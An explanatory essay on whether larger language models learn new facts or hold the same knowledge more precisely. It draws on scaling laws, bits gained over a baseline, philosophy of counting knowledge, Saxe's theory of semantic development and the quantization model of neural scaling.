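# New Knowledge or Greater Precision: How to Tell What Larger Language Models Learn That Smaller Ones Do Not

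## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

A language model is a program that predicts text by assigning a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next in a passage. It learns to do this by training on a large body of writing. Developers build such models in many sizes, and the larger models in a series usually answer questions that the smaller ones get wrong. The larger model may have learned facts and skills that the smaller one lacks altogether. Or both may have much the same knowledge, but the smaller one may hold it too imprecisely to produce the right answer.

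A small test in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difficulty. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-3 models, which range in size, for the first president of the United States (George Washington) and the second (John Adams), and measured how much probability each model gave to the possible answers. The smallest models gave no significant probability to the right name. Larger ones evidently identified the question as one about US presidents, but they put most of their probability on Washington both times. Only even larger models got both questions right.

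These models are six years old and the test has only two questions, so it doesn't show what current models can do. It is still useful because the middle stage is easy to describe. What did the largest models have that the mid-sized ones lacked?

Perhaps the mid-sized models had nothing that connected "second president" with Adams, and the largest models had learned the connection. Or perhaps the mid-sized models had a weak form of the connection, in which the word "second" raised the probability of Adams but not above that of Washington, and the largest models had a stronger form of it. Both explanations predict the same wrong answer from the mid-sized models and the same right answer from the largest. Choosing between them requires looking at the probabilities of the losing answers or at the workings of the model itself, and describing these takes some vocabulary.

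### Parameters, training data and loss

A parameter is an adjustable number inside a model. For example, a crude weather rule that multiplies today's humidity by 0.5 to get the chance of rain has one parameter, the 0.5, and changing it changes every forecast. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, and six much smaller ones, the smallest with 100,000.

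Training sets the parameters. The model receives a stretch of text from the training data and predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one). A procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the model gives a little more probability to the token that actually came next. For GPT-3, 60% of the training data came from a filtered crawl of the web, and the rest came from other web pages, two collections of books and Wikipedia. The eight main GPT-3 models each trained on 300 billion tokens, so they differ mainly in size, though the developers also adjusted a few training settings to suit each size.

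*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) gives a sense of what such data contains about presidents. It traced which training passages had influenced a model's completion of a sentence about the first president. One of these passages describes the handover of power from Washington to John Adams, the second president, so it presents the fact about Adams together with Washington's name.

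A language model's loss measures how well it predicts the next token in a text, and lower is better. If the model gave the token that came next a probability p, its loss on that token is −log₂(p) bits. Suppose the text runs "The second president of the United States was John" and the next token is "Adams". A model that gave "Adams" a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit. The loss would be 2 bits at a probability of one quarter, about 10 bits at one in a thousand, and zero at a probability of 1. Researchers average the loss over a large amount of text. Many papers use natural logarithms and give the result in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

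Two models can give the same top answer and still differ in loss. In an invented example, two models both answer "Washington" to the question about the second president, each with 60% probability, so grading only their answers would mark them equally wrong. One model gives the right answer, Adams, a probability of 2%, which is a loss of 5.6 bits. The other gives him 10%, a loss of 3.3 bits.

In the real test, Henighan and colleagues found that the loss on the correct answer fell smoothly as the models grew, even while the answers passed through distinct stages. This is only weak evidence that knowledge sharpens by degrees, because the loss can fall before a model knows anything about who the second president was. A model that has only learned to answer with the name of some president will give "Adams" more probability, and so have a lower loss, than a model that answers with random words.

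The same paper contains an arithmetic question with the same ambiguity. When asked for 6 times 4, the smallest models gave some probability to small numbers close to those in the question. Somewhat larger models began to favour multiples of 4 and 6, and the largest gave 24 a high probability. If a model narrows the answer to eight equally likely numbers, including the right one, its loss is 3 bits. Narrowing it to four reduces the loss to 2 bits. So one could describe the mid-sized models as giving a less precise version of the right answer, or equally as having learned to recognise a multiplication question but not yet to carry out the multiplication.

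Another complication is that Washington is more famous than Adams. According to *Popular but Wrong* (2025), when language models answered factual questions incorrectly, roughly 40% to 70% of the names they gave were better known than the right one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* that a frequent fact can suppress a rarer one that shares most of its wording, even when every statement in the training data is true. In their example, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea names Kim Jong Un. Washington might suppress Adams in the same way, and a wrong answer would then be poor evidence that the model lacks the fact.

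Zhang and colleagues found that this suppression grew worse in larger models, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count, whereas the presidents test suggests the opposite. The two results need not conflict, because Zhang and colleagues' main experiment used artificial data built from randomly sampled tokens, with one set of statements up to a hundred times as common as its rival. But the results show that a larger model does not always hold rare facts more distinctly.

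### Activations, width and features

Parameters stay fixed once training ends, while activations are the numbers a model computes for each input. In the weather rule, a humidity of 80 produces an activation of 40 and a humidity of 60 produces 30, but the parameter remains 0.5. A language model does this in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, applies its own parameters, and passes a new list to the next layer. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write this step as a(l) = f(l)(a(l−1)), where a(l) is the list of activations at layer l and f(l) is the computation the layer performs.

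The length of that list is the model's width. The 125-million-parameter GPT-3 model has a width of 768, and the 175-billion-parameter one has a width of 12,288. The parameter count grows 1,400-fold between them, but the width grows only 16-fold. Much of the rest of the growth goes into more layers, 96 instead of 12. Whatever a model represents about a token at a given layer has to fit into that list of numbers.

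A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this passage is about a president". A feature rarely has a single number, or neuron, to itself. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) recounts that researchers found single neurons responding to several kinds of feature. Researchers therefore usually think of a feature as a direction, which is a particular blend of many neurons. With a width of two, suppose the direction (0.6, 0.8) stands for "about a president". An activation of (3, 4) gives a reading of 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, so the feature is strongly present. An activation of (4, −3) gives 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so it is absent.

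The word "feature" has no settled definition. Joshi and colleagues use a purely geometric one, in which a feature can span several directions and need not have a meaning that people can recognise. They note that other authors require such a meaning.

The question about the presidents can also be asked about a model's features. A large model might have a direction for "first in a series", with a reading of 5 for text about the first president and 0 for text about the second. A smaller model might lack that direction, in which case the distinction is missing, or it might have the direction but give readings of 5 and 4. In the second case the distinction is present, but a little disturbance from everything else the model is representing will be enough to obscure it.

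### The scaling law

Researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, for how loss falls as models and their training data grow. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) proposed power laws: with plenty of data, loss falls in proportion to the parameter count raised to a small negative power. The version in most common use comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models:

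L(N, D) = L0 + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the average loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other symbols are constants that the researchers estimate from the results.

- L0 (Hoffmann and colleagues write E) is the loss of an ideal predictor. Text is partly unpredictable: after "she ordered a cup of", the next word may be "tea" or "coffee", and no amount of knowledge removes the doubt.
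- A/N^α is the price of limited size. It is the amount by which the best possible model with N parameters falls short of the ideal predictor, and more data does not reduce it.
- B/D^β is the price of limited training. It reflects the fact that the model took a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated L0 at 1.69 nats, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. With these values, doubling the parameter count cuts the size term by about a fifth. The formula can also be applied to the GPT-3 family, although its training data differed from theirs. For the 125-million-parameter model, the size term is about 0.72 nats and the data term 0.25. For the 175-billion-parameter model, the size term falls to about 0.06, and the data term stays at 0.25 because the data was the same. By this estimate, most of the small model's loss above L0 came from having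 too few parameters, while most of the large model's came from having too little data.

That agrees with the paper's main finding, that the large models of the time were undertrained. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained with the same amount of computation.

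*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, partly reconstructed the original data and found that the law's published constants do not fit them adequately. The formula does fit those data well with a corrected procedure, but *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that its predictions get worse the further it is extrapolated to training runs that use more compute. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) notes that the fitting method is still widely used. The form of the law matters more than its constants for the question of what larger models learn, because it separates a shortfall that more training would fix from one that it would not.

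The data term is also a reason not to tie the stages of the presidents test to particular parameter counts. Developers now train small models for far longer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, fifty times as many tokens as any GPT-3 model had. A model today may well be at a different stage from a 2020 model of the same size.

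The law does not show where an improvement came from. Henighan and colleagues interpret the loss above the floor L0 as information about the text that the model has yet to capture, but this loss measures only the amount of that information. Suppose a larger model's average loss is 0.01 bits per token lower than a smaller one's. The larger model may predict every token better by 0.01 bits, or it may do no better on 999 tokens out of a thousand and 10 bits better on the remaining one, because it has learned a name that the smaller model has not. The average is the same in both cases, so a smooth curve is compatible with either.

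### Why the answer matters for the study of model internals

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a model does from its parameters and activations. Sharkey and colleagues list among the field's aims monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous behaviour and predicting how they will act in untested situations. The systems of most concern are large, yet *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the most detailed analyses have used small ones, often toy models with only a few layers. Those findings should carry over if large models only make what small models have learned more precise, but studies of small models will miss anything new that large models learn. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) points out that reliable transfer would let researchers develop safety techniques on small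 models and then apply them to the most advanced ones. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) examines how features interact in GPT-2 small, a predecessor of GPT-3, and explicitly does not claim that its results hold for larger models.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, ran text through the early layers of GPT-2 small, converted the activations with a linear map plus a constant shift, and used the later layers of the larger GPT-2 medium to finish the prediction. The combined model's loss was 3.08, close to the 3.07 of GPT-2 small alone, which suggests that the two models organise much of their information alike. But GPT-2 medium alone had a loss of 2.77, so the combined model had none of the larger model's advantage. This could be because the small model's activations lacked some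 of the information, or because they held it in a form that the map could not bring out.

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, reports that in the Qwen2.5 family, the set of components a model uses to recall facts changes abruptly above a certain size and collapses to a single bottleneck. A diagram of these components in a smaller model would therefore be misleading if applied to a larger one. But the smaller models may hold the same facts and retrieve them differently, so the change in mechanism does not show whether the larger models know anything more.

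## When knowledge is absent and when it is only imprecise

When a small model gets a question wrong and a larger model gets it right, the small model's failure has three possible explanations. Two of them refer to a baseline, a predictor that lacks the specific fact or skill but can otherwise guess sensibly.

- The knowledge is absent if the small model does no better on the question than the baseline.
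- The knowledge is coarse if the small model beats the baseline but cannot single out the exact answer.
- The knowledge is inaccessible if the information is in the small model's internal state but does not reach its answers under the test used.

A model's answers alone don't distinguish inaccessible knowledge from absent knowledge, so a finding of absence is provisional until other tests have also failed to bring the fact out. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) propose such a test. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk club). For each fact, they gave the model the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and asked it either to continue the text or to answer a question about it. They counted the fact as encoded if most of the model's gradable responses to either prompt were right.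 They counted it as known only if the model also passed four questions without the passage, which in the Oasis example were two asking for the club and two asking for the band. Here, a fact is inaccessible if it is encoded but not known.

*Why Does ChatGPT Fall Short in Providing Truthful Answers?* (2023) gave an earlier definition: a piece of knowledge is memorised if some appropriate prompt will produce it. Taken literally, this is too broad, because a prompt that contains the answer would always work. Calderon and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the answer out of the passage.

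But their test has no category for coarse knowledge. They leave out responses that are correct at a different level of detail, and a model that has learned only the right decade will usually name a specific year, which the grader marks as wrong. Calderon and colleagues found that the share of facts neither encoded nor known fell from 85% in the smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family (1 billion parameters) to 23% in the largest (27 billion). The smallest model may have lacked some of those facts entirely and stored others too imprecisely to pass the test.

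### Bits gained over a baseline

To detect coarse knowledge, one has to look at the probability of the right answer even when the model prefers another. A convenient measure is

bits gained = log₂(p(model) / p(baseline)),

where p(model) and p(baseline) are the probabilities that the model and the baseline give to the right answer. This is the baseline's loss minus the model's loss. A gain of zero means the model does no better than the baseline, and each further bit means that the right answer's probability has doubled.

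In the earlier invented example, two models both answer "Washington" when asked for the second president, but one gives Adams 2% and the other 10%. One possible baseline uses only the fact that the answer is a US president and spreads probability evenly over the 45 people who have held the office, so it gives Adams 2.2%. Against this baseline, the first model gains −0.15 bits and the second gains 2.2, so the knowledge is absent from the first model and coarse in the second. A baseline with less information might spread probability evenly over 50,000 words. Against that baseline, the first model gains 10 bits and the second 12.3, so both seem to have some knowledge about Adams.

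The baseline doesn't affect how much a larger model adds, because the baseline's probability cancels out of the subtraction. If the larger model gives Adams 80%, it improves on the first model by log₂(0.80/0.02), or 5.3 bits, and on the second by 3 bits. The baseline is needed to tell whether the smaller model had already partly learned the fact, and so whether to describe the improvement as new knowledge or as greater precision.

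*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) uses a formula of the same form. It compares the probabilities that two fine-tuned versions of a model give to the correct label. One version is fine-tuned on complete examples. The other is fine-tuned on examples with the input left blank, so it can learn only how common each label is. The measure can be negative for a single example. For a version of BERT, an early language model from Google, that judged whether sentences were grammatical, the measure was −4.6 bits on the ungrammatical sentence "Wash you!", which means that the model gave the correct label about a twenty-fifth of the probability that the blank-input version did.

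A baseline based only on how common each answer is may be too weak. *E-BERT* (2019) reports that BERT predicted people's native languages from the sound of their names, which worked well because people with Italian-sounding names often do speak Italian. Suppose that 10% of the people in a test speak French, and that a model gives French a probability of 80% for the actor Jean Marais. The model gains 3 bits over the baseline, which gives French 10%. But if a predictor given only the name would also give French 80%, the model gains nothing over that predictor, and its correct answer is no evidence that it has learned anything about Marais himself.

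Other baselines suit other purposes. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, call an answer trivial if one could give it with the name removed from the question, such as "Earth" when the question asks where someone was born. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) uses a much stronger baseline, measuring the memorisation of text against a large model trained on the full data distribution. That model already captures most of what a good general predictor could predict, so what remains is closer to information about the particular texts.

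With artificial data, the baseline can be exact. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained models on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as birthplace and employer. Their "no knowledge baseline" is the lowest loss a model can reach by learning how common each birthplace or employer is, without learning anything about any individual. A model with a lower loss must have learned something about particular people.

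This holds on average over many people, not for each person. A model that gives Shanghai too much probability as a birthplace will beat the baseline on everyone born in Shanghai and do worse than it on everyone else. The opposite error also occurs. As soon as the models in this study learned facts about individuals, they became overconfident about people they had never seen, which would tend to make the gain negative for those unseen people.

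### A hundred founding years

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) points out that general knowledge can narrow an institution's founding year to about 500 possibilities, but a model must still store about 9 bits to identify the right one. Suppose a test asks for the founding years of 100 institutions, each with 512 equally likely possibilities, so that each answer takes exactly 9 bits. The baseline therefore gives each year a probability of 1/512.

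Small model P narrows every founding year to a span of 32 years and gives each year in the span equal probability. Its loss is 5 bits on each question, 4 fewer than if it spread its probability evenly over all 512 possible years. Small model Q assigns probability 1 to the correct year on 44 of the 100 questions and spreads its probability evenly over all 512 years on the other 56. Its loss is 0 on each of the 44 and 9 bits on each of the 56, so its average loss is 56 × 9 / 100 = 5.04 bits. A larger model assigns probability 1 to the correct year on all 100 questions.

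| Model | Bits gained | Average loss | Exact year correct | Correct on which of two is older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 on every question | 5.00 bits | 3% | 97% |
| Q | 9 on 44 questions, 0 on 56 | 5.04 bits | 44% | 72% |
| Larger model | 9 on every question | 0 bits | 100% | 100% |

P and Q have almost the same loss, but the gains on individual questions show that the larger model improves on them in different ways. It adds 5 bits to each of P's answers, which is an improvement in precision. It adds nothing to 44 of Q's answers and 9 bits to each of the other 56, so its improvement on Q consists of new facts.

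Accuracy separates P from Q, but it makes P look almost ignorant, because P is right only when it happens to pick the correct year out of 32. But P is far better than Q at telling which of two institutions is older. It can order any two whose spans differ, which is 15 pairs in 16, and it guesses the rest. Q knows both years in only 19% of pairs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) observes, some false answers seem closer to the truth than others, and marking answers simply as right or wrong ignores this.

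Whether P counts as knowing anything about particular institutions can depend on the baseline. If each question also mentions what kind of institution it is, the kind alone might narrow the year to the same 32-year span, and a baseline with this general knowledge would do as well as P. By this measure, P has no knowledge of any particular institution, and the larger model's advantage over it consists of 100 new facts. Compared with the same baseline, Q gains 5 bits on each of the 44 years it knows and loses 4 bits on each of the other 56, where it spreads its guess over all 512 years. The total is 220 − 224 = −4 bits, so Q is slightly worse than the baseline on average even though it knows 44 of the years exactly.

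Real models have features of both P and Q. Li describes factual memory in a way that resembles Q, with each model memorising only the facts that appear in text more often than that model's cutoff. Yona and colleagues give an example that resembles P. In 2023 they repeatedly asked ChatGPT for Mark Bils's birth date, and it gave three different dates, all in the correct year, 1958.

The same researchers sampled several answers to each question from Google's PaLM 2, then had the model give only what those answers had in common. Its accuracy fell steeply for less popular subjects when only the most specific answers counted, but levelled off when less specific correct answers also counted. The researchers interpret this as coarse knowledge of rare subjects, though they acknowledge that coarse answers are easier to guess. For example, a model might guess from a Russian-sounding name that someone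 was born in Russia without knowing anything about the person. The result would be stronger evidence of coarse knowledge if they compared it with a baseline given the names.

### Does the distinction depend on the units?

One might object that the difference between P and Q depends entirely on what counts as one piece of knowledge.

1. Nine yes-or-no answers are enough to specify a year among 512. The first tells whether the year is in the later half of the range, the second whether it is in the later half of what remains, and so on.
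2. A more precise model has more of these answers. P has the first four for every institution, and the larger model has all nine.
3. Each of the five further answers is something that P did not know.
4. So the larger model's advantage over P consists entirely of new knowledge, just like its advantage over Q.

Counted this way, P lacks 500 small facts and Q lacks 504. Conversely, one could treat the whole list of founding years as a single fact with 2⁹⁰⁰ possible values. P narrows these to 2⁵⁰⁰ and Q to 2⁵⁰⁴, so both models store the same fact imprecisely, and the larger model only adds precision.

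The first two premises are arithmetic. The third is true in an ordinary sense, because P doesn't know whether a year falls in the earlier or later half of its span. But the conclusion follows only if each yes-or-no answer counts as a complete piece of knowledge, equal to knowing a new institution's founding year.

Treanor (2013), in *The Measure of Knowledge*, gives reasons to doubt that knowledge comes in such pieces. One, from the philosopher Michael Williams, is that there seems to be no principled way to count beliefs. If someone believes that his dog is in the garden, he might have further beliefs that it is not in the house and not in Siberia, or the first belief might include those. Treanor adds that if there are infinitely many truths, a person who learns something is still ignorant of infinitely many, so counting unknown truths can't show that her ignorance has shrunk. Treanor's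 *Atoms and Knowledge* examines the idea that knowing what is true amounts to knowing atomic truths, without trying to settle whether it does.

Treanor's arguments are about people, but they apply equally to counting what a model knows. They only partly support the objection. If nothing makes a founding year the natural unit, nothing makes a yes-or-no answer the natural unit either. The objection would then show that the distinction between "new" and "more precise" depends on the choice of units, not that all precision is new knowledge.

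In *Knowing more (about questions)*, Habgood-Coote (2022) proposes a way to make that choice. He argues that a claim like "Dorcas knows more than Xenia" is usually incomplete until it specifies what Dorcas knows more about. On his account, one person knows more than another about a question if her knowledge rules out more of its possible complete answers. On the question of when each institution opened, P always rules out 480 of the 512 years. Q rules out 511 years for 44 institutions and none for the other 56. Once the list of questions is fixed, P has imprecise knowledge about every question, while Q has exact knowledge about some and none about the rest.

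This difference remains even if we translate everything into yes-or-no answers. P would then lack the last five answers for every institution, and Q would lack all nine for 56 of them. We would call the gaps something else, but they would be in the same places and have the same effect on what the models can do.

Even with the questions fixed, there is more than one way to measure the amount of knowledge. Habgood-Coote's method gives equal weight to every answer ruled out, so the first halving of 512 possible years counts for 256 and the last counts for 1. Measured in bits, each halving counts for one bit. If we extend his method by adding up the answers ruled out across all 100 questions, P rules out 48,000 and Q only 22,484, though they gained almost the same number of bits. Habgood-Coote accepts that several measures of knowledge may be equally legitimate.

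A more serious problem is that someone has to choose the questions. If they are about which of two institutions is older, P already has nearly complete knowledge, and the larger model has little to add. A list of the model's own features would depend less on the researcher's interests, but only if there is a fact about which features the model has and where one ends and another begins.

### Three hard cases

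Suppose there are 64 equally likely occupations, 8 of them sciences, and a small model knows that Einstein was a scientist but not which kind. When asked for his occupation, the model gives "physicist" a probability of 1/8, against a baseline of 1/64. It has gained 3 bits over the baseline and is 3 bits short of certainty, so its knowledge is coarse. But if the question is "Which kind of scientist was Einstein?", the question already reveals that he was a scientist, and the baseline rises to 1/8. The same model, still giving "physicist" a probability of 1/8, now gains nothing over the baseline, so its knowledge counts as absent.

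A list of features could give another description, in which the model has a feature for scientists but not one for physicists. These descriptions are compatible because each is relative to a different list or baseline. So the claim "the small model knows this only coarsely" is incomplete until we state the question and the baseline.

A second difficulty arises with rules. A model that multiplies small numbers correctly and large ones incorrectly may have memorised a table of small products, in which case its answers to larger problems should be no better than the baseline's. It may estimate every product, so its answers to large problems are wrong but about the right size. Or it may follow the correct procedure and make occasional slips.

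In the last case, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete 3 steps without error 86% of the time, but 20 steps only 36% of the time. A larger model with 99% reliability would complete 20 steps 82% of the time. It might seem to have learned long multiplication when it is only following the same procedure more reliably. To establish this, a researcher would have to include the steps in the list, not just the final answers, or examine the pattern of errors.

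The definitions fit worst when a model confuses two entities. Suppose two colleges with similar names were founded in 1750 and 1890, and a small model has learned both years but not which college each belongs to. For each college, it gives both years a probability of one half, which is a gain of 8 bits out of 9. This counts as coarse knowledge, but a wrong guess is off by 140 years, which isn't a near miss in any ordinary sense. The missing bit is also the same for both colleges, since learning which year belongs to one determines the year of the other.

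If a larger model can tell the two colleges apart, whether it has learned something new depends on which features the small model had. The small model may have had no feature that separates the colleges, or it may have had one that was too weak to affect the answer, and the gain in bits is the same in both cases.

If the small model confidently swaps the two years and gives the right one a probability of only 0.1%, its gain is about −1 bit. Its knowledge then counts as absent under the definition, which is misleading because the model has learned both years but attached them to the wrong names. The mid-sized models that answered "Washington" to both questions about presidents may have made a similar error. To avoid such confusions, Li excludes researchers whose names are likely to belong to several people. This makes a test of factual memory cleaner, but it also removes cases where a larger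 model's main advantage might be keeping similar things apart.

### Learning categories from coarse to fine

An older theory of how networks learn categories describes a case in which the units are not arbitrary. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) analyses a network that learns the properties of items, for example that a canary can fly. The network has one hidden layer between its input and output, and it is linear, meaning it only multiplies and adds.

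The training data for such a network breaks down mathematically into a set of distinctions. One separates animals from plants, another separates birds from fish, and another separates flowers from trees. (Technically, they come from the singular value decomposition of the table of correlations between items and properties.) Each distinction has a strength s, which reflects how much of the data it explains. The time the network needs to learn it is approximately

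t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε),

where τ is a constant that sets the pace of learning and ε is the distinction's small initial strength in the network. Apart from the logarithm, a distinction with a third of the strength takes three times as long to learn. Broad distinctions explain more of the data than fine ones do, so the network learns to separate animals from plants first, then birds from fish, and finally one item from another.

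If the network starts with very small weights, it makes almost no progress on a distinction for a long time and then learns it quickly. But its response to "canary" becomes more specific in stages, from an animal to a bird to a canary. So in the same training run, the network acquires new knowledge if we count distinctions and becomes more precise if we track its response to "canary". The distinctions come from the structure of the data, not from an observer's choice of questions.

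The network can also get worse at one fact while it improves overall. Partway through training, it has learned that salmon and canaries are both animals but not what separates fish from birds, so it begins to predict that salmon can fly. The error disappears once it learns the finer distinction. Saxe and colleagues show that this happens because training reduces the total error across all items, which sometimes temporarily increases the error on one of them. A negative gain on a single question can therefore be a sign of partial learning.

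In a version of the theory with noisy data, some categories never emerge. The network can learn a category only if a quantity called its coherence exceeds 1. Coherence increases with the number of items and properties in the category and with how clearly the category stands out from the background. In a domain of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, a category with 40 items and 40 properties has a coherence of 1.26, so the network can learn it. A category with 30 of each has a coherence of 0.71, so the network would not learn it at all.

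The theory is mainly about training time, and a small model is not simply a large one that stopped training early, but the mathematics also has an implication for size. For example, a linear network with a hidden layer of 10 neurons can represent at most 10 independent distinctions, and it minimises its error by keeping the strongest. A narrower network would then lack the finest distinctions altogether, so its answers about individual items would be coarse. This limit does not carry over directly to language models, because they are not linear and their features can overlap.

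Zucchet and colleagues found a similar order of learning in a small language model with about 44 million parameters. The model first learned how common each birthplace and employer was. Its loss then stayed at the no-knowledge baseline for a while before it began to learn facts about individuals. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. Models of other sizes learned in the same order, so the result is evidence about what models learn first rather than what small models never learn.

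## The theory that knowledge comes in separate pieces

Saxe and colleagues' linear network learns one distinction after another, starting with the broadest. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, go further and suggest that, in general, what networks learn comes in indivisible pieces. They call these pieces quanta, after Max Planck's assumption that energy comes in discrete amounts. A quantum might retrieve a fact or carry out an algorithm, and a model either has it or doesn't.

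On this theory, when a larger model answers a question that a smaller one gets wrong, the smaller one lacks a piece of knowledge that the larger one has. This is the clearest case for new knowledge. The theory would also answer the objection about units, because the model itself would determine what counts as one piece.

The theory consists of three hypotheses.

1. Good prediction depends on a list of quanta, and a model's performance depends on which of them it has learned.
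2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, so they have a natural order from most to least useful. Well-trained networks learn them in that order, and larger networks get further down the list.
3. The frequencies with which text calls for the quanta follow a power law.

The second hypothesis implies that a large model has everything a small one has, plus more. It corresponds to weak superposition, in which a model represents the most frequent features and leaves out the rest.

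### How separate pieces produce a smooth curve

Number the quanta from the most to the least used, and let p(k) be the probability that predicting a randomly chosen token requires quantum k. The third hypothesis is then

p(k) = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1),

where α is a positive constant and ζ(α+1) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the simplest version of the theory, each token requires exactly one quantum. The loss on that token is b if the model lacks the quantum and a smaller number, a, if the model has it.

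Now take a model that has learned the first n quanta.

- With every quantum, its average loss would be a.
- Each missing quantum k adds b − a to the loss on a fraction p(k) of tokens. The excess loss is therefore (b − a) times the sum of p(k) over all k greater than n.
- For large n, an integral approximates the sum. The integral of k^−(α+1) from n to infinity is n^−α / α.

The result is

L(n) − a ≈ (b − a) / (α ζ(α+1)) × n^−α,

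so the excess loss is proportional to n^−α. The curve looks smooth because each late quantum is so rarely needed that learning it barely changes the average. Michaud and colleagues get nearly the same law if a model that lacks a quantum guesses according to how common each token is, although the formula then has an extra logarithmic factor.

To relate n to model size, the researchers assume that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, C. A model with N parameters can then hold about N/C quanta, and its excess loss is proportional to N^−α. They measured an α of 0.083 on Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI. At that value, halving the excess loss takes about 4,200 times as many parameters (2^(1/0.083)).

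This is because rare quanta together cover a large share of tokens. With α = 0.083, the 1,000 most common quanta would cover 46% of tokens. Covering 73% would take the 4.2 million most common, which would halve the uncovered share from 54% to 27%.

The figure of 4,200 depends strongly on the floor that the loss is approaching. The exponent of 0.083 is close to the 0.076 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, whose formula has no floor. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula has a floor and an exponent of 0.34 for parameters. With that exponent, about eight times as many parameters would halve the part of the loss due to limited model size.

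A model may also lack a quantum because the data contains too few examples of it. If learning a quantum takes a fixed number of examples, the excess loss falls with the amount of data D as D^(−α/(α+1)). Michaud and colleagues compared this prediction with exponents from earlier studies and found the results too messy to support or contradict it. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still builds on the theory, deriving a law in which parameters and unique data together determine how many skills a model learns.

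### Five hundred small tasks

To show that this mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial problem out of 500 subtasks. Each input has 100 random task bits and 500 control bits, exactly one of which is on to indicate the subtask. Each subtask has its own fixed set of three task bits, and the network must compute whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. The subtasks' frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4, so the most common appears about 6,000 times as often as the rarest.

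The researchers trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. The average loss fell smoothly with network size, roughly as a power law. However, each subtask had a rough size threshold above which networks learned it. Larger networks learned more subtasks, approximately in order of frequency.

When the researchers varied α, the exponent for parameters did not match it exactly. It was too low for small values of α and too high for large ones. The researchers suggest that a network's size may affect how well training works as well as how much the network can hold.

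The experiment shows that many sudden gains can add up to a smooth curve. It is much weaker evidence about language, because coarse knowledge barely helps in this task. A network that has identified two of the three relevant bits still has a 50% chance of being right, which is no better than guessing. A language model that has narrowed a founding year to the right decade, however, can predict the year far better than chance.

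### Losses on individual tokens

Michaud and colleagues then ran Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting those that convert tokens to and from activations) on about 10 million tokens of real text from a large collection called the Pile, and recorded the loss on every token. The exponent of 0.083 comes from the six smallest models. The seventh and largest did not fit the curve.

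If every token required one quantum, and a and b were the same for all tokens, the losses would form two peaks, one for tokens whose quantum the model had learned and another for the rest. The researchers found no such pattern. Losses near zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them, but they contributed little to the average loss. Most of the average came from tokens with a loss of around 5 to 10 bits.

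This rules out only the simplest version of the theory. Tokens that a model cannot yet predict might have very different losses, since a common word is easier to guess than a rare name, and that alone could spread out the second peak until it disappears. But a theory that allows for this no longer predicts a different shape than gradual learning does.

The researchers also followed individual tokens across the range of model sizes. The loss dropped sharply at one size for some tokens, but for most it fell at several sizes. They borrowed terms from genetics to describe the two cases, calling a token monogenic if predicting it depends on a single quantum, as cystic fibrosis depends on a single gene, and polygenic if several quanta each improve the prediction.

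Suppose a sentence about the second US president ends with "Adams". One quantum might be the knowledge that a surname comes next, another that the surname belongs to a president, and a third that it belongs to the second president. If models learned these quanta at three different sizes, their predictions of this token would improve in three steps. Smaller models would know the answer only coarsely, in the sense used here, even though each step added something entirely new. The quantization model therefore allows for coarse answers, but explains them as the result of missing quanta.

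### Grouping predictions by their gradients

Michaud and colleagues looked for quanta using gradients. The gradient for a token has one number per parameter, which shows how a small change in that parameter would affect the loss on the token. If a model uses the same internal machinery to predict two tokens, their gradients should be similar.

The method takes a lot of computation, so the researchers applied it only to the smallest Pythia model. They chose 10,000 tokens that the model predicted confidently and correctly, leaving out many that it could have copied from earlier in the text. They measured the similarity between every pair of gradients and used a standard clustering algorithm to sort the tokens into 400 groups.

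Many of the groups made sense. In one, the model had to continue numerical sequences, which required the same skill even though the right answers differed. In most groups, every case involved predicting the same token, usually for the same reason.

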